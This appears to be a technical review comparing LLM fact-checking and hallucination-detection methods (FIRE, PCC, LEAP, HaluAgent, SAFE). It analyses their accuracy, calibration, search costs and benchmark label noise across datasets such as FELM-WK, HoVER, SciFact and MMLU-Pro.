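The models' confidence was most clearly misplaced on FELM-WK. Xie and colleagues found that the models were most confident on this dataset and answered without searching even when they could not write out their reasoning. GPT-4o-mini missed 48 of the dataset's 85 false claims. But SAFE missed just as many after five searches per claim, so searching would probably have repaired few of these errors. FIRE saved money by skipping searches that were probably not worth their cost under the earlier rule, even though the model was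 too confident.

A control that gave GPT-4o-mini the same 190 searches but assigned them to claims at random could distinguish between the two explanations. If accuracy fell, the model's choices of when to search had helped. Comparing FIRE only with no search and with five searches per claim cannot distinguish between them, because on easy claims almost any rule that searches less will save money and lose little accuracy.

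### What caused the failures

Xie and colleagues examined 135 wrong verdicts by hand. They don't name the model that produced them, but the number from each dataset matches the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Main cause | FELM-WK | FacTool-QA | BingCheck | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear claim or wrong label | 33 | 8 | 3 | 44 |
| Wrong or insufficient knowledge | 15 | 21 | 14 | 50 |
| Faulty or overly strict reasoning | 11 | 8 | 7 | 26 |
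| Debatable claim | 7 | 8 | 0 | 15 |

The researchers attributed 44 failures, about a third, to problems in the datasets. Thirteen items were not claims, such as the name "Elvis Presley" on its own. Another 20 were ambiguous or subjective, and 11 probably had the wrong label. Half of the failures on FELM-WK fall into this group, which makes the FELM-WK results weaker evidence of overconfidence.

Among the 50 knowledge failures, 16 came from false facts in the model's memory. FIRE most needs to avoid these errors, because the model relied on its memory when it should have checked. Another 30 came from missing or inaccurate evidence. In some of those, the model also didn't search, while in others it searched but didn't cover every part of a long claim. Xie and colleagues suggest splitting such claims further, since a single decision about whether to search doesn't suit a text with several facts.

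Many of the reasoning errors would have remained even with more evidence. In one, the model rejected a claim about "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the evidence called the game "Word-Cross Puzzle". The debatable cases included a claim about how fortune cookies reached San Francisco, which sources disagree about.

Two later reviews also found many errors in labels. Cao and colleagues examined 166 cases in FacTool-QA, BingCheck and Factcheck-Bench where their checker disagreed with the label. They sided with the checker in about 54% of cases and with the label in 33%, and could not decide the rest. One label wrongly marked as false the claim that Justice William O. Douglas was still alive in 1980, although he did not die until January of that year. The reviewers relied on evidence the checker had collected, which may have favoured its verdicts. Huang and colleagues used blind re-annotation on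 Factcheck-Bench, which raised their agent's estimated accuracy from 82% to 93%.

Reviewing only the cases where the checker and the label disagree can overstate accuracy, because it misses cases where they agree but are both wrong. Even so, the labels are too noisy to rank two checkers that differ by a few points. Wrong labels are less likely to explain FIRE's extra missed hallucinations on FacTool-QA, where Xie and colleagues found ambiguous claims among the failures but no wrong labels.

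### Tests with newer models

Hong, Luo and Wan (2025) reran FIRE and SAFE with GPT-4.1 in *EMULATE*. FIRE's recall on false claims in FacTool-QA was 0.68, compared with 0.64 for SAFE, so FIRE no longer trailed SAFE as it had with GPT-4o-mini. FIRE also had the higher macro-F1 on all three datasets, by 0.02 on FacTool-QA, 0.04 on Factcheck-Bench and 0.14 on a larger sample of BingCheck. The tendency to miss more hallucinations may therefore have come from GPT-4o-mini rather than from FIRE. Hong and colleagues don't report costs, so it is unclear whether FIRE achieved these results with few searches when using GPT-4.1.

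Search makes a larger difference on specialised claims, even for recent models. In *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026), Wang, Ma and Ni tested FIRE on scientific claims from SciFact and health claims from HealthFC.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy without retrieval (%) | Accuracy with FIRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | SciFact | 66.5 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | HealthFC | 60.9 | 74.0 |
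| Qwen3.5-4B | SciFact | 59.2 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | HealthFC | 50.2 | 71.9 |

These gains of 13 to 22 points contrast with the near-zero effect of search on BingCheck, which supports the view that some of the original tests were easy. Part of the gain may come from fewer abstentions. Without retrieval, GPT-5.2 had high precision but low recall on both labels, which suggests it often declined to choose a label, and this counted as an error. FIRE has to choose, so on HealthFC it answered more claims but was wrong more often when it did, with an average precision of 72.6%, compared with 84.2% without retrieval. The comparison did not include SAFE, so it can't show whether FIRE's savings hold on these claims.

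Search can also lower accuracy when it returns poor evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that adding retrieved passages made Llama 3.1 models less accurate on climate claims from social media. Replacing the retrieved passages with ones chosen by annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across models. FIRE runs the same risk because it adds search results to its evidence without filtering them.

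Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether searching again after the first search helps, using Qwen 3.5 9B and a design related to FIRE's. Their gate always searches once, then lets the model decide whether to search again. The experiment therefore tests the later rounds of FIRE's loop but not the decision to skip the first search, which accounts for most of FIRE's savings. When the evidence was easy to find, the gate used 2.1 to 2.5 model calls per claim, about twice as many as a single search. Accuracy was the same on two datasets and 5.4 points lower on the third. The first search had already found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so later searches could add almost nothing.

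With full document collections, where evidence was harder to find, accuracy after a single search fell by 17 to 29 points. Further searches did not recover the loss, although the gate's accuracy rose by one to four points in one rerun. Some of these differences may be noise, since the model changed its verdict on 20 of 293 claims when Pavlíček and colleagues repeated a run on the small collections with identical inputs.

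## PCC: measuring confidence in two ways and choosing the search to match

FIRE lets the model decide whether it is confident enough to answer. PCC (Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency), published in January 2026, measures the model's confidence in two ways and uses the results to decide whether to search and what kind of search to run.

### Why verbal confidence is a weak guide

The PCC paper argues that FIRE skips searches it needs because it relies on verbal confidence, which tends to be too high. But FIRE prompts the model for a decision rather than a confidence score, so evidence about stated scores applies to it only indirectly.

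That evidence is strongest for small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Because their stated confidence hardly varies, a checker can't use it to decide which claims need a search.

Larger models have the problem too. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured six open models' confidence in each possible answer to multiple-choice questions. In the usual chat format, all six instruction-tuned models were less well calibrated when they stated a percentage than when the researchers read the probability of the word "true". For Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE was 0.41 for the stated percentage and 0.11 for the probability.

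The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. A checker that prompts a model to rate a verdict it has just written may therefore get an inflated confidence score.

Some of the lost information may still be inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' internal states contain well-calibrated information about accuracy, but the confidence the models state is almost unrelated to it.

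Other results are more favorable to stated confidence. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated and token-based confidence were about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages stated confidence had a higher expected calibration error (0.56, against 0.43 for token probability). *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that slow, step-by-step reasoning improves the calibration of stated confidence, even in models that don't normally reason this way.

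Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, found that verbal scores separated true claims from false ones better than token probabilities did. Across nine datasets and three small models, verbal scores had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the best probability measure. But that test used the probability of the claim's wording, while PCC uses the probability of the verdict. The verbal method also had the help of ten worked examples and written reasoning. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which signal performs better can depend on how researchers measure them, even when the answers are the same. The evidence for PCC's approach therefore comes mostly from its own tests.

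### Two measures and four actions

The first measure, internal certainty, is the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to the two verdicts:

certainty = |P(true) − P(false)|.

DyDecomp uses the same quantity to reward its splits. PCC prompts the model to think step by step but return only the label, so it doesn't write out its reasoning first.

The second measure is reasoning consistency. The model writes rationales on the assumption that the claim is true, and others on the assumption that it is false. An NLI model then scores how strongly they contradict each other, from 0 to 1:

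consistency = 1 − mean contradiction.

The idea is presumably that a model will cite the same facts under both assumptions if it has learned them, and will otherwise make up different ones to fit each.

Each measure is either high or low, which gives four possible actions:

| Certainty | Consistency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answer without searching |
| High | Low | Targeted search: write a query that would settle the disagreement between two rationales |
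| Low | High | Reflection: suggest a query or keywords that would resolve the doubt |
| Low | Low | Deep search: let a search agent refine its queries over several rounds and combine the evidence |

In an invented example, the model assesses the false claim that Sydney and Melbourne became rivals because Canberra was made the capital. It gives "true" a probability of 0.80 and "false" 0.15, with the remaining 0.05 going to other words. Its certainty is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65.

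According to one rationale, the choice of Canberra set Sydney and Melbourne against each other, but according to the other, they were rivals long before Canberra existed. If the mean contradiction is 0.70, consistency is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. With both thresholds at 0.5, certainty is high and consistency is low, so PCC runs a targeted search, perhaps for "Sydney Melbourne rivalry before Canberra". FIRE could have accepted the same claim in its first round without searching.

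The consistency measure can also mislead. A model that follows instructions closely may make up reasons for a claim that it would otherwise confidently label false. Its rationales would then contradict each other, and PCC would run an unnecessary search. The opposite error, skipping a needed search, is more serious. If the model produces the same false fact under both assumptions, both measures can be high, and PCC accepts the claim without searching. PCC would therefore have difficulty catching consistent errors of the kind that Tan and colleagues studied.

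PCC's thresholds are fixed, and its designers warn that they may not suit other models or subjects. A user would probably need labelled examples to set them.

### Better calibration, mostly from consistency

The PCC paper reports the ECE of each signal for five models on three datasets. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the scientific claims in SciFact, the ECE was 23.53 points for verbal confidence and 12.91 for PCC. The other rows in this table are averages over the five models.

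| Dataset | Verbal | Certainty alone | Consistency alone | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, Gemini-2.5-Pro only | 23.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 12.9 |
| SciFact | 31.3 | 28.8 | 21.2 | 20.1 |
| FELM-WK | 28.5 | 28.5 | 22.7 | 21.4 |
| HoVER | 42.0 | 39.0 | 25.4 | 27.4 |

PCC was better calibrated than verbal confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. This is good evidence against using raw verbal confidence, but weak evidence for combining the two measures. In the paper's results, PCC had the lowest ECE in only 5 of the 15 combinations, although the paper describes it as lowest in nearly all settings. Consistency alone was lowest in nine and certainty alone in one. Averaged over all 15, the ECE was 23.1 points for consistency and 23.0 for PCC.

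Certainty did little better than verbal confidence. Its ECE was lower in eight combinations and higher in seven. It was worse on all three datasets with Gemini-2.5-Pro but better on all three with the smaller Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Besides using different signals, the verbal prompt called for written reasoning before the verdict, while the certainty prompt called for the label alone. The two prompts can therefore produce different verdicts for the same claim. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* measured this effect on multiple-choice questions in African languages, where its two prompts led to the same answer only 73% of the time.

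PCC separated correct verdicts from wrong ones better than verbal confidence did, as measured by AUROC, except with GPT-4o on SciFact. Its lower ECE therefore isn't only due to lower confidence scores, which can reduce ECE without improving that separation.

PCC's scores were still far from accurate probabilities. Their ECE ranged from 13 to 33 points, compared with about 3 points for corrected verbal confidence in Ding and colleagues' test. That test used different questions and a different model, but verbal confidence corrected in the same way would be a stronger baseline for PCC than raw verbal confidence.

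### SciFact and HoVER as tests

The main accuracy tests use FELM-WK, on which Xie and colleagues had tested FIRE, and two harder datasets. One of these, SciFact, comes from *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Annotators wrote claims based on sentences that cite earlier research, and an expert then negated some of them to create false claims. Changing "higher" to "lower" can reverse a label, so a checker needs to identify the direction of an effect as well as its subject.

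SciFact's labels record whether particular abstracts support a claim. Wadden and colleagues point out that deciding whether a scientific claim is true overall would take a systematic review. PCC searches Google and may find studies that disagree with the chosen abstract. The PCC researchers dropped claims without clear evidence and used the remaining 187. SciFact's development set has 188 claims with clear evidence, 124 supported and 64 refuted. With that mix, always answering "true" gives an F1 of 0.79 on true claims, and always answering "false" gives 0.51 on false ones.

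HoVer claims combine facts from up to four Wikipedia articles. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) gives an example about the car that the racing driver Trevor Bayne drives and the 1997 CART rookie of the year. The checker must identify the car as a Ford Fusion and the rookie as Patrick Carpentier before checking how they are connected. The top 100 results of a simple keyword search included all the necessary articles for 80% of two-article claims but only 15% of four-article claims. The PCC test used 190 of the four-article claims.

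HoVER's "not supported" label covers both refuted claims and claims the evidence can't settle, and the PCC test treats all of them as false. Jiang and colleagues discuss the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. The claim is true, because Bale starred in *The Fighter* that year and its director, David O. Russell, is American. But it is labeled not supported because the evidence mentions only a film by an English director. A good web search could lead the checker to a correct verdict on such a claim, and the test would mark it wrong.

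### Accuracy compared with FIRE

These are the main F1 scores that the PCC paper discusses:

| Model | Dataset | Label | FIRE | PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HoVER | false | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | HoVER | false | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | FELM-WK | true | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | SciFact | false | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | HoVER | false | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | HoVER | true | 0.26 | 0.43 |
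| Mistral-7B | SciFact | true | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | SciFact | false | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | FELM-WK | true | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | FELM-WK | false | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | FELM-WK | true | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 | FELM-WK | false | 0.65 | 0.68 |

PCC usually scored higher, but it scored lower on false SciFact claims with Mistral-7B and tied on true FELM-WK claims with GPT-4.1. Older fixed checkers did worse on true FELM-WK claims with GPT-4o-mini, where SAFE scored 0.68, Factcheck-GPT 0.55 and FacTool 0.48. On those same claims and with the same model, FIRE scored 0.72 without search, slightly higher than with search. Always answering "true" would score 0.70.

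The largest gain came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest OpenAI model in the tests. The F1 scores imply that FIRE caught only about 12 of FELM-WK's 85 false items and PCC about 55, while false alarms rose from about 6 to 26. Overall accuracy rose from about 57% to 69%, but the baseline was weak because FIRE had accepted nearly every item as true. With GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives PCC only about two fewer wrong verdicts than FIRE out of 184, so PCC may add little to a strong model on claims of this kind.

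The HoVER gain is harder to interpret. Always answering "false" would give an F1 of 0.67 on false claims if the 190 claims had the same label mix as HoVER's development set, and 0.74 if they had the training set's mix. FIRE's 0.66 with GPT-4o is below both figures, and PCC's 0.76 is only 0.02 above the higher one.

PCC also scored 0.52 on true HoVER claims with GPT-4o, the best result among the checkers tested. Its two scores imply that it judged about 129 of the 190 claims correctly, or 68%, and accepted only about 33 of the true ones. If the sample had the development set's mix of true and false claims, PCC would have rejected about 60 true claims and accepted almost no false ones. If it had the training set's mix, those figures would be about 46 and 15. In both cases, PCC would have wrongly rejected more than half of the true claims.

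The wording of HoVER claims also reveals some of the labels. A model that Jiang and colleagues trained on HoVER was right 63.7% of the time without any evidence, so the test does not measure search alone. That figure isn't directly comparable with PCC's 68% because it includes easier claims that involve two or three articles.

### A better signal or a better search?

PCC changes both the confidence signal and the search, so a gain in the main tests could come from either. This matters most for HoVER, where some claims require evidence from four articles and a deep search agent can use what it finds in one article to look for the next. The gain might appear even if the checker sent every claim to that agent, regardless of confidence.

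One experiment tested PCC's confidence signal separately from its search method by keeping FIRE's search module and changing only the signal that triggers a search. PCC had a higher macro-F1 than FIRE on FacTool-QA, FELM-WK and SciFact with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The gains were most noticeable with GPT-4o-mini on FacTool-QA and FELM-WK. This is the best evidence that PCC's confidence signal is useful, but the experiment did not include HoVER.

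The accuracy comparison between PCC and FIRE also doesn't hold the number of searches equal. GPT-4o-mini searched rarely under FIRE, so a signal that merely triggered more searches might also have been more accurate than FIRE. Setting the thresholds so that PCC and FIRE search equally often could rule this out.

All 16 of the PCC paper's F1 scores for FIRE, SAFE, FacTool and Factcheck-GPT on FELM-WK match those Xie and colleagues had published, so the paper appears to have reused the old scores instead of running the checkers again. Google's results had probably changed between the two studies, and the OpenAI models may have too, so part of any difference between PCC and the other checkers could come from the date of the test. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem in their own comparison by rerunning or adapting every method, including FIRE, with the same evidence and labels.

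The FIRE scores for SciFact and HoVER can't have come from the same source, because Xie and colleagues didn't test either dataset. Small differences there are still uncertain, since a gap of three percentage points in accuracy on 190 claims is only about six verdicts.

### Targeted or deep search

PCC's four-way choice is useful only if different claims benefit from different searches. The researchers tested this by running both targeted and deep search on claims where one measure was high and the other low. Their table gives these macro-F1 scores:

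| Certainty and consistency | Dataset | Deep search | Targeted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| High certainty, low consistency | SciFact | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| | FELM-WK | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| | HoVER | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Low certainty, high consistency | SciFact | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| | FELM-WK | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| | HoVER | 0.46 | 0.52 |

For claims with high certainty and low consistency, targeted search performed best on all three datasets. This makes sense because two conflicting rationales show which fact the checker has to look up. A general search may return plenty of material on the subject without settling that fact.

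For claims with low certainty and high consistency, the paper's table contradicts its text on two of the three datasets. The text reports a higher score for deep search on all three, with 0.65 against 0.61 on SciFact and 0.52 against 0.46 on HoVER. The table swaps the scores on those two datasets but also has deep search ahead on FELM-WK.

The disagreement between the text and the table affects the main argument for choosing between searches. If the text is right, targeted search suits one group of claims and deep search the other, so PCC benefits from telling them apart. If the table is right, targeted search does better in five of the six comparisons, and a checker could use it for all of these claims with little loss. Each group is also small, because it is part of a dataset with at most 190 claims, so a few verdicts could account for a difference of four points. The comparison leaves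 out claims that score low on both measures, for which PCC always uses deep search.

### What the measurement costs

The PCC paper presents fewer searches as a benefit, but its appendices report neither the total cost nor the number of searches. Before PCC can decide not to search, it must produce a verdict and at least one rationale for each assumption, then compare them with an NLI model. FIRE, by contrast, can settle an easy claim with one model call.

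FIRE's costs allow a rough estimate of what measuring consistency would cost. Running FIRE without search on 559 claims cost Xie and colleagues $1.70 with GPT-4o and $0.11 with GPT-4o-mini. If a rationale costs about as much as a verdict with written reasoning, two rationales per claim would cost $3.40 and $0.22. With search, FIRE cost $3.95 and $0.34 in total for the same claims, so measuring consistency could cost most of that before PCC ran any searches.

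The NLI model is small and would add little to the cost. The rationales don't depend on each other, so a checker could generate them at the same time to avoid some of the delay. Deep search would add much more to the cost for the claims that need it. PCC may still be worth the money if it prevents enough errors, but the published results don't support the claim that it is cheaper than FIRE.

PCC also needs token probabilities, which some providers don't supply. The researchers had to run the Gemini models through Google's Vertex AI because the standard Gemini interface didn't provide these probabilities. A checker without access to them could use consistency alone, which needs only the model's written rationales and was about as well calibrated as the combined score. The checker would then have only one measure for choosing among the four actions.

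## LEAP: planning the check for each claim

While FIRE and PCC adapt the search, LEAP (Learning to Evaluate and Adaptively Plan) adapts the whole plan for checking a claim, including what to verify, in what order and with which tools. Bao and colleagues published LEAP in November 2025 for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a single graphics card.

The LEAP paper argues that a single search-and-verify routine fails when the error lies in a relation or an inference. A search can confirm every fact that a claim mentions without testing how those facts are related, as with the false causal claim about Sydney and Melbourne. Training a small model to copy the routine doesn't help, because the model also copies the routine's limits. It may then write a plausible plan that never tests the doubtful part of the claim.

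### HaluAgent, the main rival

HaluAgent is the trained checker that Bao and colleagues mainly have in mind. *Small Agent Can Also Rock! Empowering Small Language Models as Hallucination Detector* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced it so that small open models could check text, code and arithmetic. HaluAgent splits an answer into sentences, picks a tool for each one, and reviews all the results together before giving a verdict. Its tools include a search engine, a calculator, a code interpreter, a word counter, and a tool that compares a sentence with its context. This last tool calls GPT-4, so HaluAgent still depends partly on a large model.

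To train it, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 work through 2,500 items from five datasets and kept the 2,017 records that were free of tool errors and ended in the correct verdict. They then fine-tuned two versions of Baichuan2-Chat, a Chinese open model, on these records. On test items from the same datasets, accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 46% to 80%. GPT-4 reached 85% with the same steps and tools and 70% without them, though all of these models are now old.

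In one of the paper's examples, a driver covers 200 miles in 3 hours, stops for half an hour, and covers another 150 miles in an hour and a half. The answer gives the total time as 4 hours. HaluAgent sent the sum to the calculator, got 5, and flagged the sentence. It then accepted the next sentence, which divides 350 miles by 4 hours and gets 70 miles per hour instead of 87.5. HaluAgent still labeled the answer as a whole correctly.

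HaluAgent is adaptive by this report's definition because it chooses a tool for each sentence, so LEAP is again being compared with another adaptive checker, as it was with FIRE. Cheng and colleagues call HaluAgent autonomous, but Bao and colleagues call it fixed because it learned from records of a single procedure.

### Learning from failed checks

LEAP divides the work between four roles, each played by a language model with its own prompt. For each training claim, they run through this loop:

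1. The planner identifies the type of question and writes a strategy. It first retrieves lessons from past failures on similar claims.
2. The actor carries out the strategy, alternating between reasoning and tool calls. It has the same tools as HaluAgent, plus examples of earlier strategies that worked or failed.
3. The critic scores the completed check.
4. If the score is negative, the reflector diagnoses the failure and writes a better strategy, which goes into the planner's memory.

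The reflector has to write general lessons that leave out details of the claim that failed. For example, a lesson might be to test each legal element of a crime separately, which the planner can apply to other crimes.

OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the teacher, played all four roles on 1,000 tasks from HaluEval and 1,000 from MMLU-Pro, two benchmarks described below. This produced 1,889 strategies. Bao and colleagues call these distinct in their main text, but count 928 unique ones in the appendix. Performance on HaluEval peaked at about 1,400 strategies and then fell slightly, which the researchers attribute to the planner retrieving less relevant lessons from a larger memory.

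### Scoring a strategy

The score is called the advantage, a term from reinforcement learning for how much better an outcome was than expected:

A = R − V − λN,

where R is the success of the check, V is the critic's score for the strategy, N is the number of tool calls and λ is the penalty for each call.

Suppose R is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, V is 0.6 and λ is 0.05. After two tool calls, a correct verdict has an advantage of 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3, and a wrong one has −0.7. If the claim is easy and V is 0.95, the same correct verdict has an advantage of −0.05. The formula therefore gives a higher advantage to strategies that succeed where success was uncertain and that need few tool calls.

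This only makes sense if V is a forecast. But under the prompt Bao and colleagues published, the critic grades a finished check from −4 to 3, with points for a correct verdict and for a precise and efficient process. If the formula used that grade unchanged, a perfect check would have an advantage of at most 1 − 3 = −2, and LEAP would treat it as a failure. The researchers may have rescaled the grade or used a different quantity, but the published formula and prompt are inconsistent.

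### Training the small models

Bao and colleagues kept 1,075 records that had a correct verdict and a positive advantage, and used them to fine-tune three students (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model). Each student has separate add-on weights for the planner, actor and critic, so that training for one role doesn't interfere with another. The text of these records cost $0.71 to generate at OpenAI's prices, not counting discarded runs.

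The student's critic learns to predict the advantage from the claim and the strategy alone, so it can score a strategy before the actor uses any tool. If the predicted score is below a threshold, the reflector points out weaknesses and the planner writes a new strategy. This score differs from confidence in FIRE or PCC, which concerns the verdict. Bao and colleagues write that the actor executes only validated strategies, but in their published algorithm a revised strategy goes to the actor without a second score.

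The LEAP case study is a claim about solicitation, conspiracy and attempted murder. The claim is wrong because it applies "attempted murder" to an accidental death, and the crime requires an intent to kill. HaluAgent checked the whole claim at once, found only general information and accepted it.

LEAP's planner first proposed analysing the legal definitions of the three crimes. The critic's score for this strategy was too low, so the planner replaced it with one that verified the core elements of each crime. The actor then checked attempted murder as a separate question and found the error.

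Much of the improvement in this example came from splitting the claim. A fixed pipeline that splits every claim would also have checked attempted murder separately, and could have found the error if the splitter had kept the link to the accidental death. The example shows how LEAP works but is weak evidence that a checker needs a new plan for each claim.

### Accuracy on three benchmarks

The tests used 300 items from HaluEval, 300 from MMLU-Pro and 200 from XTRUST, a multilingual benchmark. Bao and colleagues retrained HaluAgent on the same source data as LEAP, using the same three student models. The table gives accuracy and F1 in per cent, with "hallucination" as the positive label.

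| Student | Benchmark | LEAP, accuracy / F1 | HaluAgent, accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HaluEval | 74.19 / 75.00 | 70.55 / 71.33 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 69.81 / 75.31 | 54.68 / 55.00 |
| | XTRUST | 64.00 / 66.36 | 61.93 / 64.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HaluEval | 70.00 / 71.88 | 69.83 / 71.92 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 64.23 / 71.18 | 56.41 / 54.05 |
| | XTRUST | 64.50 / 63.59 | 63.30 / 59.65 |
| Mistral 8B | HaluEval | 74.00 / 74.17 | 73.49 / 72.85 |
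| | MMLU-Pro | 63.21 / 71.15 | 54.29 / 70.37 |
| | XTRUST | 57.50 / 61.54 | 46.43 / 59.46 |

Two of the accuracies for HaluAgent with Llama come from the paper's breakdown by label. The main results table has 69.36 and 54.41 instead, which don't fit the reported average and are probably misprints.

LEAP was more accurate than HaluAgent in all nine comparisons. With Qwen, its average accuracy was 69.89%, compared with 62.58% for HaluAgent. Its lead was 8 to 15 points on MMLU-Pro but less than 4 on HaluEval, where it was under 1 point for two of the three student models.

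LEAP's lead over HaluAgent is smaller if all 800 test items are counted. The accuracies that Bao and colleagues report for each label imply that LEAP with Qwen was right on 520 of 744 items and HaluAgent on 480 of 767. The missing items may be checks that ended without a usable verdict, which a user would consider failures. If they count as wrong, average accuracy is 65.0% for LEAP and 60.0% for HaluAgent.

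On HaluEval, the two checkers are then nearly equal, with 207 and 206 correct verdicts out of 300. MMLU-Pro accounts for 33 of LEAP's 40 extra correct verdicts, and XTRUST for 6. With Llama, the same calculation gives 64.4% for LEAP and 59.9% for HaluAgent, and most of the difference again comes from MMLU-Pro.

LEAP is also slower, averaging 18.45 seconds per item with Qwen, compared with 12.32 for HaluAgent. Over 800 items, that adds about 82 minutes, or roughly two minutes for each extra correct verdict. Someone checking a medical report might accept the delay, but it is long for a chatbot that has to answer within seconds.

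The Qwen student's accuracy was within about half a point of its teacher's on all three benchmarks, where the teacher, GPT-4o mini, scored 73.67%, 69.31% and 64.50%. The student's size therefore probably wasn't what limited LEAP's accuracy. A stronger teacher might raise the scores, and much stronger ones now exist.

### More hallucinations caught, more false alarms

MMLU-Pro consists of difficult exam questions with up to ten answer choices. Many require several steps of reasoning, so a checker may have to work out the answer itself instead of looking it up. Planning ought to help most on such questions, and LEAP's results are strongest on MMLU-Pro.

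With Qwen, LEAP detected 85.92% of the hallucinations in MMLU-Pro but correctly labeled only 51.22% of the faithful answers. HaluAgent detected 50.99% of the hallucinations and correctly labeled 59.06% of the faithful answers. The counts that follow are inferred from percentages like these.

| Student | Checker | Missed hallucinations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HaluAgent | 74 of 151 | 52 of 127 |
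| | LEAP | 20 of 142 | 60 of 123 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HaluAgent | 81 of 151 | 38 of 122 |
| | LEAP | 27 of 148 | 71 of 126 |

With Qwen, LEAP missed 54 fewer hallucinations and raised only 8 more false alarms, so it wasn't just flagging answers more readily. With Llama, it also missed 54 fewer hallucinations but raised 33 more false alarms, which is a much worse trade-off.

Bao and colleagues say they made LEAP cautious deliberately, for situations in which a missed hallucination is dangerous. That is reasonable if a person reviews everything LEAP flags. LEAP would work badly as an automatic filter, because it would block about half of the correct answers to questions like these.

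This weakness is hard to see from F1 alone. On MMLU-Pro, LEAP's F1 was 71.18 with Llama and 71.15 with Mistral, barely above the 70.97 that flagging every item would get. Its accuracy was 8 to 9 points above the 55% from flagging every item.

### FIRE, SAFE and FacTool on small models

Bao and colleagues also reran three earlier checkers with the small models in place of the large ones they were designed for. These are the averages over the three benchmarks, again as accuracy and F1:

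| Checker | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 56.38 / 65.53 | 52.16 / 67.24 | 59.15 / 67.27 |
| SAFE | 53.73 / 64.25 | 59.64 / 69.75 | 54.96 / 67.75 |
| FIRE | 60.97 / 66.13 | 61.72 / 69.26 | 53.87 / 66.95 |
| HaluAgent | 62.58 / 63.62 | 63.36 / 62.92 | 62.75 / 66.55 |
| LEAP | 69.89 / 72.88 | 66.54 / 69.71 | 65.90 / 69.77 |

Most of these checkers have F1 scores close to the 67 that flagging every item would give, and SAFE with Llama scores slightly higher than LEAP. LEAP has the highest accuracy with all three student models, but on MMLU-Pro with Mistral it is only about one point ahead of FacTool, a fixed pipeline (63.21% against 62.26%).

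FIRE was more accurate than both fixed pipelines with Qwen and Llama but less accurate than either with Mistral. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the choice of model also changed how often FIRE searched. If a small model's confidence is a poor guide to what it gets right, using it to decide when FIRE stops searching could easily work worse than running a fixed number of searches.

LEAP's student models had been fine-tuned on checking tasks from two of the three benchmarks, while FacTool, SAFE and FIRE ran on models without that training, so the gap between LEAP and these three checkers can't be attributed to planning alone. HaluAgent is the fairer comparison because it had the same training data as LEAP.

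On MMLU-Pro with Qwen, SAFE's accuracy of 55.81% and F1 of 68.28 imply that it caught about 86% of the hallucinations but wrongly rejected about four-fifths of the faithful answers. Bao and colleagues attribute its poor accuracy to splitting answers into facts, which makes it miss faulty connections between them. That explanation does not fit these results well, because a checker with this flaw would miss many hallucinations. It fits HaluAgent better, which accepted about half of the hallucinations in MMLU-Pro with Qwen and Llama.

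### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

HaluEval may measure the style of an answer as well as its truth. Each item in its question-answering part has a passage, a question, a right answer and a hallucinated one (*CHORD*, 2026). The 10,000 questions come from an older dataset, HotpotQA, and language models wrote and filtered the false answers (*Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, 2025).

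Friel and Sanyal (2023) report in *ChainPoll* that the false answers average 66 characters and the true ones 14, and that 90% of the true answers but only 5% of the false ones have fewer than 25. On a balanced sample, a rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would be right about 92% of the time.

If Bao and colleagues drew their items from this part of HaluEval, that rule would beat LEAP's 74% by a wide margin without checking anything. LEAP clearly didn't rely on length alone, but a gain of a few points on such data could come from picking up on style. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) finds the same problem on three other question sets, where simple rules based on answer length can match detectors such as semantic entropy.

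Bao and colleagues kept only one of the three benchmarks, XTRUST, out of training, so it tests whether LEAP works on unfamiliar material. With Qwen, LEAP leads on XTRUST by about two points, or 128 correct verdicts against 122, which could easily be chance. With Mistral, it leads by 11 points, but its accuracy of 57.5% is only slightly better than the 56% from accepting every answer.

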